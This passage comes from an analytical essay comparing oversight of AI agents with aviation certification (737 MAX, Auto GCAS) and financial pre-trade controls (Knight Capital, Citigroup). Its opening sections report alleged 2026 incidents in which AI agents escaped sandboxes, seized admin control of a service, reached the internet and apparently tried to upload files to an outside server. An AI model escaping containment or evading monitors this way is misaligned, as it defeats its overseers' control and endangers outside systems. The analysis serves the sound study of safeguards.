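| Training run, 20 September | Sandbox with restricted internet access | OpenAI | OpenAI, within minutes, as California alleges |

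California's complaint also lists alleged incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, the shared-code repository RubyGems, and Australian government websites. It claims that OpenAI has told investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. As IBTimes UK points out, that does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

Condon notes that several other AI companies have made their own disclosures. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), said that the lawsuit singles out one company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the organisations it had notified. The same article mentions a warning that came from outside the developer. Cohere, an AI company that is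 independent of Alibaba but competes with it, said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The company says training resumed 11 days after the pause began, which would mean the pause began on 20 September, the day of the escape, rather than the 25th.

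After the security work of July and August, OpenAI had spent the pause setting teams of agents to attack its own defences. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says these agents found unknown flaws and configuration mistakes that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet. It repaired these, and says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI had said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so it both ran the controls and judged when they were good enough.

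### Did external enforcement fail?

One can read the July escape as a failure of external enforcement. OpenAI's sandbox and network controls ran outside the models and could block what they attempted, but the agents got out anyway. Independent operation alone would not have made the sandbox secure, because another operator would probably have installed the same package service, with the same unknown flaws.

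The alternative reading is that the enforcement was never complete and never independent. After any breach, a defender of external checks can point to the route the agents used and call the mediation incomplete, which would make the claim about completeness impossible to disprove. The claim is stronger here because OpenAI had the facts beforehand. By 5 July its staff had seen agents reach the internet through the shared service and take administrator control of that service, and two days later agents were working beside a repaired version of it.

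OpenAI's later exercise suggests that complete mediation is very hard in a research environment, where agents need to install software and run any code they write. A payment system that accepts one login and a few fixed fields has far fewer routes to close. The July incident is therefore a stronger argument against the idea that a sandbox can hold a highly capable hacking agent indefinitely than against the invoice company's gateway.

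As a remedy, OpenAI calls in its technical report for additional security controls that overlap and are "independent", meaning they do not all fail together. That should help with completeness, but OpenAI would still run every control. OpenAI also describes the committee that oversees its safety work as independent, though that committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's own foundation.

An independent operator might have acted sooner, but that is a guess. An outsider would have had no evaluation results to lose by calling a halt on 27 June or 7 July, but would have needed to know what OpenAI's staff had seen in late May, which OpenAI's leaders did not know. None of the outsiders in 2026 had both the information and the power to stop a run. Hugging Face could act only on its own systems, METR and Redwood got their transcripts after the attack, and California went to court four months later.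 An outsider with both would also have had to accept some false alarms, because a hacking test produces suspicious activity even when every agent stays within bounds.

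## How does aviation combine certification with limits enforced in flight?

Civil aviation gives one outside regulator both the information and the power that outsiders lacked in the AI incidents of 2026. In the United States, that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which reviews an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it, inspects the factory, and can ground every aircraft of a type. The FAA leaves checks on individual manoeuvres to the pilots and to automatic systems it has approved as part of the design.

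Aviation has a very good safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and one passenger death on US airlines in more than ten years. The FAA requested the review after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, to examine how the agency had approved the aircraft's flight controls. A former head of the US accident investigation board led the panel, which included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

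### Four layers of approval

The FAA approves the design, the factory and each finished aircraft separately. The table follows the definitions in the airline blog post *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* (View from the Wing, 2026) and adds the oversight that continues after approval.

| Layer | What the FAA wants to establish | Example from the 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design complies with the regulations | Amended certificates for the MAX 8 in March 2017 and the MAX 10 in October 2026 |
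| Production certificate | The manufacturer can repeatedly build aircraft that match the design | An updated production record for the MAX 10 in October 2026 |
| Airworthiness certificate | This particular aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate | One for each new aircraft, at the end of production |
| Continuing oversight | The factory and the aircraft in service still meet the requirements | Factory audits, and the grounding of March 2019 |

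Each layer requires its own approval. A month after the FAA approved the MAX 10's design, Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026). The third layer takes much less work for software, because comparing fingerprints shows whether two copies of a program are identical, while people build each aircraft separately and can make a new mistake on every one.

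Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an existing design must show that the changed parts, and the parts those changes affect, meet the applicable standards. Boeing certified the MAX under this rule as the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and some of the standards applied to it dated from that year. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, which worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover the combined effect of many changes, how systems interact, or how pilots would cope with the result. A developer that replaces the model inside an invoice agent and tests only the features it meant to improve takes a similar risk.

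### Who makes the findings

Boeing employees often determine whether a Boeing aircraft complies with FAA rules. This is delegated certification, called Organization Designation Authorization in the United States. Boeing's ordinary engineers supply data to a separate unit inside the company, whose members decide whether the design or the aircraft complies. Boeing hires and pays these members, but they legally act for the FAA when they make those decisions. The FAA chooses which decisions to delegate and audits the unit's work.

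In a July announcement, the FAA (2026) described the unit as an independent group within the company. The unit is separate from the engineers whose work it judges, but it isn't independent in the sense used so far, because its members depend on the manufacturer for their jobs.

The FAA relies on manufacturers' engineers mainly because it has too few of its own. View from the Wing estimates that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, historically with fewer than 100 assigned to Boeing, while Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft better than any outsider could. Most aviation authorities delegate for the same reason. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not by itself compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved.

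During certification of the 737 MAX, the FAA office responsible for Boeing had to make its own findings on the matters it kept and also supervise the Boeing unit that handled the rest. A review panel thought that staff shortages may have left too few specialists on the project, and found that some of the office's engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of it. The office delegated a high percentage of the findings to Boeing employees. The panel heard of signs of undue pressure on those employees and recommended that they be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

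### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had new, more fuel-efficient engines and different aerodynamics from earlier 737s. In some sharp turns at high speed, it risked failing the FAA's handling requirements. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer.

MCAS depended on the angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the air flowing towards it. If that angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. When MCAS received a high reading, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots did not have to command or approve this.

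Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds because flight tests had shown unacceptable behaviour near a stall. The review's chair, Christopher Hart, asked in his covering letter whether poor communication was part of the reason nobody dealt with the consequences of making a "relatively benign" system much more aggressive.

Each 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic majority staff, describes what happened when that sensor gave a wrong reading.

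On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches.

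The next day, a new crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times amid many confusing alarms, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after take-off. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

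The committee's staff also describe doubts about maintenance at both airlines and say Lion Air had a reputation for hiring inexperienced pilots. But both pilots on the Lion Air flight that crashed had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. If a crew needs a third pilot to work out the problem, the aircraft has a weakness, even if the other two pilots could have done better.

Like a runtime check, MCAS followed a fixed rule, acted in seconds and did not wait for human approval. Its software worked as Boeing had designed it to, but acted on a false reading. The invoice company's gateway could make the same kind of mistake if the supplier file contained a wrong entry. However, a gateway that wrongly refuses a payment leaves the money where it is, while MCAS moved part of the aircraft, so a wrong intervention was itself dangerous.

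### A calculation that left out the accident

Before certification, engineers classify each possible failure by its effects and set a limit on how often it may happen. Boeing classified the MCAS failure as "hazardous", which required a probability no higher than one in ten million.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the safety assessment met this limit by multiplying two probabilities. One was the chance that the system would fail. The other, set at one in a thousand, was the chance that the aircraft would be in a particular, unusual range of flight conditions at the time. The effect on the required reliability was large:

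> 10⁻⁴ (system fails) × 10⁻³ (aircraft in those conditions) = 10⁻⁷

With the second factor, MCAS could fail a thousand times more often and still meet the target. According to the panel, using the factor this way is not the industry's standard method of showing compliance, and the factor was meant for choosing which flight tests to run. It is also hard to see how the factor could apply to a false sensor reading, which can make MCAS act as if the aircraft were near a stall when it is climbing normally, as it was after both take-offs.

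The assessment also relied on the pilots. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react, and Boeing used the resulting four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so

> 0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which a pilot should be able to overcome. A pilot who took eight seconds would face more than two degrees.

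The panel found no studies that supported the guidance. The three-second reaction time dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. FAA studies of private pilots had found delays of many seconds and sometimes minutes. A NASA study of working airline pilots also found much longer times than the guidance assumed, even for events they expected. Unlike an airline crew on an ordinary flight, a test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond. The four-second figure also describes a single movement of the stabiliser, whereas the Lion Air crew had to deal with more than 20 activations.

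These assumptions made pilots part of the safety case for MCAS, a system most of them had never heard of. The description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual during certification, so the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need was not fully aware of the system either.

### What the regulator did not know

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the agency had received information about it in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with each other. This made it difficult for anyone to see what the whole system could do. Boeing had not consistently updated the safety documents as the design changed. It also had not identified MCAS as subject to the FAA's rule on how crews use installed equipment, so nobody assessed MCAS against that rule.

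The panel believed that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have demanded a formal paper on the unusual way MCAS used the stabiliser. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the smaller tail surface that pilots move with the control column. The panel was judging in hindsight, but it identified a specific document that someone could have requested in time, and a specific question that someone could have asked.

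OpenAI had a similar information gap between its own teams in July 2026. On the MAX, the gap existed both within Boeing and between Boeing and the FAA. Replacing Boeing's certification staff with FAA employees would not have closed it if those employees had received the same incomplete information.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accused Boeing's management of a lack of transparency and the FAA of "regulatory capture", in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The international panel put more emphasis on staffing, outdated guidance and a process that examined the aircraft piece by piece. Both investigations can be right, because a regulator that trusts a company too much has less reason to hire specialists who might question it.

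After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations, which the committee's staff took as evidence that the regulations were at fault. Hart argued more generally that written standards are less likely to cover every situation as systems become more complex, so meeting them all does not guarantee safety. He wanted designers to remove hazards where they could and to depend less on pilots to rescue the aircraft.

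### Grounding, reform and another accident

The FAA's strongest power is to ground a fleet, but it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after the second crash. Nine days after the first crash, of a Lion Air flight, it issued an emergency order to add instructions to the flight manual for when the stabiliser moves by itself. The MAX continued to carry passengers for another four months. Three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the agency banned it from flying in the United States.

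The FAA then appointed a board of independent experts to evaluate a new version of MCAS (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). The version that returned to service in November 2020 compares readings from both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. Each of these changes to the runtime mechanism would have made the 2018 failure less dangerous, regardless of who had certified the aircraft.

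Congress reformed aircraft certification in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Among other things, the law requires more documentation of safety assessments and more attention to how people use the aircraft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). The MAX 10, the largest MAX, was the first commercial aircraft certified under the full law. Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights totaling more than 2,000 hours, and the FAA approved the design on 20 October 2026. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports that the agency had required an enhanced angle-of-attack sensor system. Airlines had waited for the aircraft since it first appeared at an air show in 2017, although not all of the delay was due to the new law.

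The FAA also took back some of Boeing's delegated powers. In November 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. When MAX deliveries resumed, FAA staff reviewed each newly built aircraft in person.

Those reviews did not prevent the next accident. In January 2024, a door-sized panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The aircraft had entered service only a few months earlier, so the FAA, not Boeing, had presumably issued its airworthiness certificate. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) attributes the accident to sloppy work at Boeing's factories. Even an independent inspector at the end of the production line may not be able to see a mistake that workers have already covered with the cabin wall.

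The FAA responded by limiting how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build, which gave the company a strong reason to fix its factory. The limit was still 38 a month in September 2025, according to Virginia Business' *FAA restores Boeing’s self-certification for 737 Max, 787* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the agency also sought $3.1 million in fines over alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The fines were small for a company of Boeing's size, so the production limit was probably the more effective penalty.

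### Returning the power to sign

FAA officials had tried to restore Boeing's power to issue certificates in August 2023, a few months before the accident. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so, according to View from the Wing. Inspectors were finding problems with the 737 more often at the time, and officials based their case for the 787 on only three inspections.

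The FAA was more systematic the next time. From 29 September 2025, it and Boeing issued certificates in alternating weeks, an arrangement the FAA (2025) called limited delegation. In July 2026 the agency reported that quality findings over eight months had been comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own. It fully restored Boeing's power to issue certificates on 20 July. Boeing had kept its wider authority to act for the FAA throughout, and the agency had renewed that authority for three years in May 2025.

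Alternating weeks are a sensible test because both groups inspect aircraft from the same factories during the same period, so the results should have differed if Boeing's staff had been much more lenient. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and its staff may be less strict when there is no FAA week to compare with theirs. The test is therefore better evidence of how Boeing's inspectors acted during the comparison than of how they will act in 2028. Similar findings could also mean that both groups missed the same hidden faults.

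FAA administrator Bryan Bedford argued that the change would let his inspectors spend more time on problems earlier in production. That is a reasonable response to the door-panel accident. So delegation can improve safety if the regulator uses the time it saves for checks the manufacturer can't do as well or won't do.

### Run-time assurance

Certification has trouble with a controller that is too complicated for anyone to verify. Engineers can fly it for thousands of hours without meeting the situation in which it fails. Run-time assurance avoids having to prove that such a controller is always right. The best-known version is the Simplex design, which computer scientists developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

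1. A complex controller flies the aircraft in normal conditions. It may perform very well, but nobody has proved that it's safe.
2. A simple controller can bring the aircraft back to a safe condition. It may fly less efficiently, but engineers can verify it thoroughly.
3. A monitor decides which of them is in control.

The monitor must check whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft, as well as whether the aircraft is safe now. An aircraft diving steeply 100 metres above the ground is still in the air, but no controller can save it. Engineers therefore work out a smaller set of conditions from which the simple controller can still recover. At each step, the monitor predicts what conditions the complex controller could put the aircraft in before the next step. If any of them could be outside the recoverable set, the monitor switches to the simple controller.

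The complex controller can then be wrong, or even hostile, without causing the accident the monitor is there to prevent. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the simple controller, the switch between them, and the recoverable set, which depends on a model of how the aircraft moves. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published the approach as standard F3269 in 2017. The standard first covered unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to verify by ordinary means, and ASTM later widened it to aircraft systems in general.

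The payment gateway has no simple controller because refusing a payment is usually safe enough. In flight, a monitor that blocks a command has to replace it with another, and it has to act far enough ahead of the violation for the recovery to work.

Zabolotnii counts Simplex among the closest technical predecessors of runtime checks on AI agents, and notes that such designs enforce rules about actions in a modelled environment. The need for a model is their main limitation outside engineering, because many actions an office agent can take have no model for calculating which states the system can recover from.

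### How a fighter avoids the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is run-time assurance with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. It is a military system, so FAA certification does not apply. NASA, Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory developed it over nearly three decades, and the US Air Force began installing it on F-16s in 2013. The pilots it protects have often lost consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented, or concentrated so much on a target that they didn't notice the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

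The system takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and compares its predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. On the F-35A, another fighter, Janes reports that the system first prompts the pilot, takes over if the pilot does not respond, and then hands back control.

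Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so a system that intervened whenever the ground was near would be a nuisance and possibly a danger. The Air Force Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS begins the recovery "at the last instant", when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. This delay limits unwanted interventions.

The strong pull is what makes it possible to wait so long. For an aircraft at constant speed *v*, diving with its wings level at an angle γ and pulling *n* times the force of gravity *g*, the height it loses before levelling out is approximately

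> height lost = (v² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second needs about 134 metres of height to level out with a 5 g pull, and about 513 metres with a 2 g pull. It is descending at 100 metres a second, so the harder pull lets the system wait nearly four seconds longer before it intervenes. Many pilots who had the situation under control would act in that time. The real calculation must also allow for roll, changes in speed, uneven ground and map errors, and the safety margin reduces the extra time.

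Researchers could also test the recovery many times, which is harder with most emergencies. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one series of F-16 tests over the mountains and canyons of California included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours.

Before installing Auto GCAS, the Air Force expected it to save 14 F-16s, ten people and $530 million over the aircraft's remaining life, according to DefenceTalk. By an early count after installation, it had saved four pilots. One was a student who lost consciousness during training. His instructor, quoted by Air Combat Command, saw the jet pull out of a rapid descent but could not tell whether the student had woken up. The cockpit recording later showed that Auto GCAS had made the recovery.

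Four cases is a small number for a fleet of several hundred aircraft, but the evidence for each is unusually clear. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive was going to hit the ground, whereas it is much harder to know what would have happened if a payment gateway had allowed a suspicious bill. A full assessment would also count the times the system took over when it should not have, since MCAS shows how much harm an unwanted intervention can do.

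| | MCAS as first certified | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Make the aircraft's handling meet the rules | Prevent a collision with the ground |
| Information used | One angle-of-attack sensor | Satellite position, a terrain map and the predicted path |
| Intervention | Pushes the nose down, again and again while the reading stays high | Rolls upright, pulls up, then returns control |
| Likely result of a false alarm | The aircraft goes towards the ground | The aircraft goes away from the ground |
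| What pilots knew | Little or nothing, because the manual left it out | What the system does, from squadron briefings |

The most important difference for other runtime checks is probably the effect of a false alarm. An unnecessary 5-g pull can hurt someone or ruin an attack, but it usually gains height, which the pilot can use to recover. A false alarm from MCAS made the aircraft lose height shortly after take-off, when it had little to spare. The designer of a payment gateway can likewise work out what would happen to the company if the gateway acted on false information a hundred times.

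Auto GCAS is also narrow. It can avoid only the terrain on its map. Preventing collisions between aircraft, the second largest category of F-16 accidents, requires another system. The Air Force has worked on combining the two systems, which will require rules for cases where avoiding one hazard means flying towards the other.

### Aircraft that learn, or fly without a pilot

In ordinary certification, engineers write down what a system should do and trace each requirement to the software that carries it out. A system that has learned from data is hard to certify this way because nobody wrote most of its rules. Regulators have moved cautiously. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them.

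In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule for small drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. A manufacturer would declare that its drone meets accepted standards, and the agency could accept this declaration in place of the usual certificates. This is self-certification, backed by a regulator that can reject the declaration. Asking for less proof makes sense when an aircraft carries no passengers, although people on the ground still bear some of the risk.

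In the World Economic Forum article *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong imagines a pilotless air taxi above a city. A thunderstorm blocks its route, communications are failing and another aircraft has entered the same corridor. The onboard system, a remote operator or air traffic control could each decide what to do next, and Yi argues that the industry has not settled which of them should.

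Yi proposes defining in advance which decisions the machine can make alone, which need a person's confirmation, and which it can make in an emergency and explain afterwards. The first two categories resemble the invoice agent's $10,000 limit. The emergency category has no obvious use in a payment system, because payments can nearly always wait. Yi also asks whether a permission remains valid after the weather, data or software changes. Similarly, Shajari's design reduces a trading agent's authority when the evidence for it expires. Yi's proposals are one academic's suggestions and have no legal force. Meanwhile, the FAA has chosen eight partners for a pilot programme on air taxis and is running simulations with people in control, to learn how air taxis can share airspace and airports with other aircraft.

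### Where the comparison with AI agents weakens

Auto GCAS works because engineers can predict where an aircraft will be in a few seconds. The terrain is fixed, and the force an F-16 can pull is known. No equations predict how a supplier will respond to an email or what a GitHub maintainer will do with a piece of code. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is a limit on something a program can measure exactly, such as money spent or the number of files changed. Such a limit covers only the totals that someone thought to count, as the twenty payments of £499 showed.

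Aviation also has few designs to certify. The FAA can spend years on one type because airlines will fly it for decades. More than 30 customers had ordered 1,555 of the MAX 10 by the time it was approved. An AI developer may replace its model several times in a year, and customers connect each version to different tools. Certifying every combination of model and tools in the same depth would be impossible. But the MAX suggests that approving only the changes is dangerous, especially when a small function gains more power between reviews.

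Aviation's third advantage is that governments investigate serious accidents. Indonesian investigators published a final report on the Lion Air crash within a year, and the international panel spent two weeks reviewing certification documents that Boeing held. OpenAI also let outsiders examine the attack on Hugging Face, but it set the limits of their inquiry. Investigating an accident does not always prevent another, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened before the final report on the Lion Air crash was ready. But the FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, before anyone had fully explained it, and the aircraft did not carry passengers again until regulators had seen the flaw corrected.

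## How does finance stop a faulty trading system?

Financial regulators require firms to check trading orders before they reach the market, using what the industry calls pre-trade controls. They do so because a faulty trading program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour, so an instruction to stop it would usually come too late. In aviation, by comparison, the FAA could ground the 737 MAX within days of a crash. In the United States, most of the duty to check trading orders falls on brokers.

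### Orders that skipped the broker

A hedge fund that isn't a member of an exchange has to trade through a broker that is. By 2010 many brokers let large customers trade electronically under the broker's identification code. Some customers' orders passed through the broker's computers first. Others went to the exchange without passing through them, and if nobody checked these orders first, traders called this "naked" access. It could make trading faster and cheaper, and it helped customers keep their strategies confidential.

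The broker was legally responsible for every order sent under its code, but with naked access it might not know what those orders were. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided to end the practice. In announcing its new rule, the SEC (2010) noted that some brokers simply relied on customers' assurances that they had suitable controls.

It also calculated what a short delay could cost. Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes:

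> 1,000 × 120 seconds = 120,000 orders
> 120,000 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

### What the market access rule requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. Brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011.

| Part of the rule | What the broker must do | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and capital limits | Block orders that would take a customer, or the whole firm, over a limit set in advance | Runtime enforcement |
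| Erroneous orders | Block orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates | Runtime enforcement |
| Legal restrictions | Block orders that break rules applying before a trade, such as a ban on a customer trading a certain share | Runtime enforcement |
| "Direct and exclusive control" | Run the checks itself, except for some that it may allocate to a customer that is also a registered broker | A rule about who operates the check |
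| Regular review | Review at least once a year whether the controls work, and document the review | Internal review |
| Chief executive's certificate | Certify each year that the controls comply with the rule | Self-certification |

The rule therefore combines runtime enforcement with self-certification. The broker, not the SEC, approves the software before use and chooses its limits, and the broker's chief executive signs a statement that they comply. The controls only have to be "reasonably designed" to stop bad orders, so one bad order getting through doesn't by itself break the rule.

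"Direct and exclusive control" means a hedge fund can't raise its own limit or switch off the check. The check on the fund's orders is external and largely independent, although the broker earns money from the fund's trading and may not want to annoy it. But the rule also covers the broker's own trades and mistakes by its own software. In those cases, the broker checks its own systems, much as OpenAI ran the sandbox that held its own agents. The broker does have a strong reason to be careful, because it has to pay for its own bad trades.

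### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, explains how this happened.

Knight used a program called a router to divide each customer's order, the "parent", into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors, and Knight wrote new router code for it. This code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

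Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't test Power Peg again. In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check, and nobody noticed. On that server, the reused setting would now start Power Peg, which no longer had a working way to stop.

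Knight's staff had a warning that morning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived.

The faulty code made 4 million trades while processing 212 small customer orders. After 45 minutes, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million. The faulty trading also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

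Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and any such procedure would have had to work quickly. Under OpenAI's 2026 rule, staff have 30 minutes to establish whether a severe alert is false. At Knight's average rate, the unwanted positions would have passed $4 billion in that time.

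### The two missing checks

Knight had several checks on orders entering the router, but no adequate check on what came out. A router that only divides orders should never trade more shares than the customer asked for. Before sending each child order, a simple check could have required that

> shares already traded + shares in open child orders + shares in the new child order ≤ shares in the parent order

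Another part of Knight's system had recognised that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. The orders were correct when they entered the router, so the check had to come after it. The rule therefore required a control immediately before orders left for the market. Knight had a price limit, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

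The second missing check was an automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. Trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order went into a holding account with a limit of $2 million. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in about a second. Passing it didn't stop the orders, because Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent them.

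Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen only displayed trades after they had happened and couldn't block new ones. It didn't show the limits or raise an alert, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

### What the certificate certified

Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't look for similar ones elsewhere.

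Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012, five months before the trading failure. The SEC found the certificate defective because it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was a mistake and that the chief executive believed the controls complied. Eight senior employees who had signed similar statements believed the same. Even with the correct wording, the certificate would have been false, though the chief executive would have signed it in good faith.

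Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC (2013) charges, the first brought under the rule, and had to hire an outside consultant, acceptable to the SEC's staff, to review its software and controls. The trading loss was about 38 times the penalty. The risk of such a loss already gave Knight a much stronger financial reason to find the fault than any likely fine would have, so weak incentives don't explain the failure very well. The people reviewing the controls hadn't thought of this kind of fault. An outside reviewer might have missed it too, but comparing what goes into a router with what comes out doesn't require anyone to foresee that a technician will forget a server.

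### Limits set too high

Unlike Knight's account limit, which was low enough but disconnected, Merrill Lynch's limits worked but were too high to be useful. For example, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), Merrill set a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so it would block an order only if it exceeded 60 days' trading.

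The SEC found that Merrill caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. Two stocks briefly fell by 99%, and Google's shares fell by nearly 3% in less than a second. Some of Merrill's trading strategies had limits of 25 million shares per order. Merrill cut these limits to 50,000 shares after the investigation began, which suggests it could have operated with far lower limits all along.

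Merrill paid $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the rule. The SEC also found that Merrill had violated the requirement for chief executive certification in 2013 and 2014.

A list of controls wouldn't reveal this problem, since Merrill had a size limit and the software enforced it. To find it, someone would have to compare the limit with normal trading. The invoice company could make the same mistake by setting its agent's payment limit at $10 million to avoid complaints about refused payments.

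### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a collection of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

The incident began with a human error, but automatic systems then handled the orders, and the records show what each control did. The figures below come from the *Final Notice* (2024) that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Citigroup's two UK regulators, published when it fined the firm.

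| Stage | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Order entry | Two blocks that the trader couldn't override | Stopped $248 billion |
| Warning screen | The trader overrode every warning that allowed it | Stopped nothing |
| Final confirmation | The screen showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" | Stopped nothing |
| Arrival at the trading algorithm | Automatic checks blocked seven orders | Stopped about $7 billion |
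| During selling | Four automatic controls suspended 242 orders | Suspended $163 billion |
| Fourteen minutes after entry | The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the remaining orders | $1.4 billion already sold |

The controls and the cancellation prevented the sale of more than 99% of the basket, but the trader still sold about 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

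The firm's London trading desk had no block on the total value of a basket, which would have stopped the basket at the first step. The equivalent New York desk had had one since 2013. London had only a warning at $100 million, and even that failed because the system couldn't get the market data needed to calculate the total. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the firm's other UK regulator, reports that the system displayed a message saying it couldn't find the value and let the trader continue.

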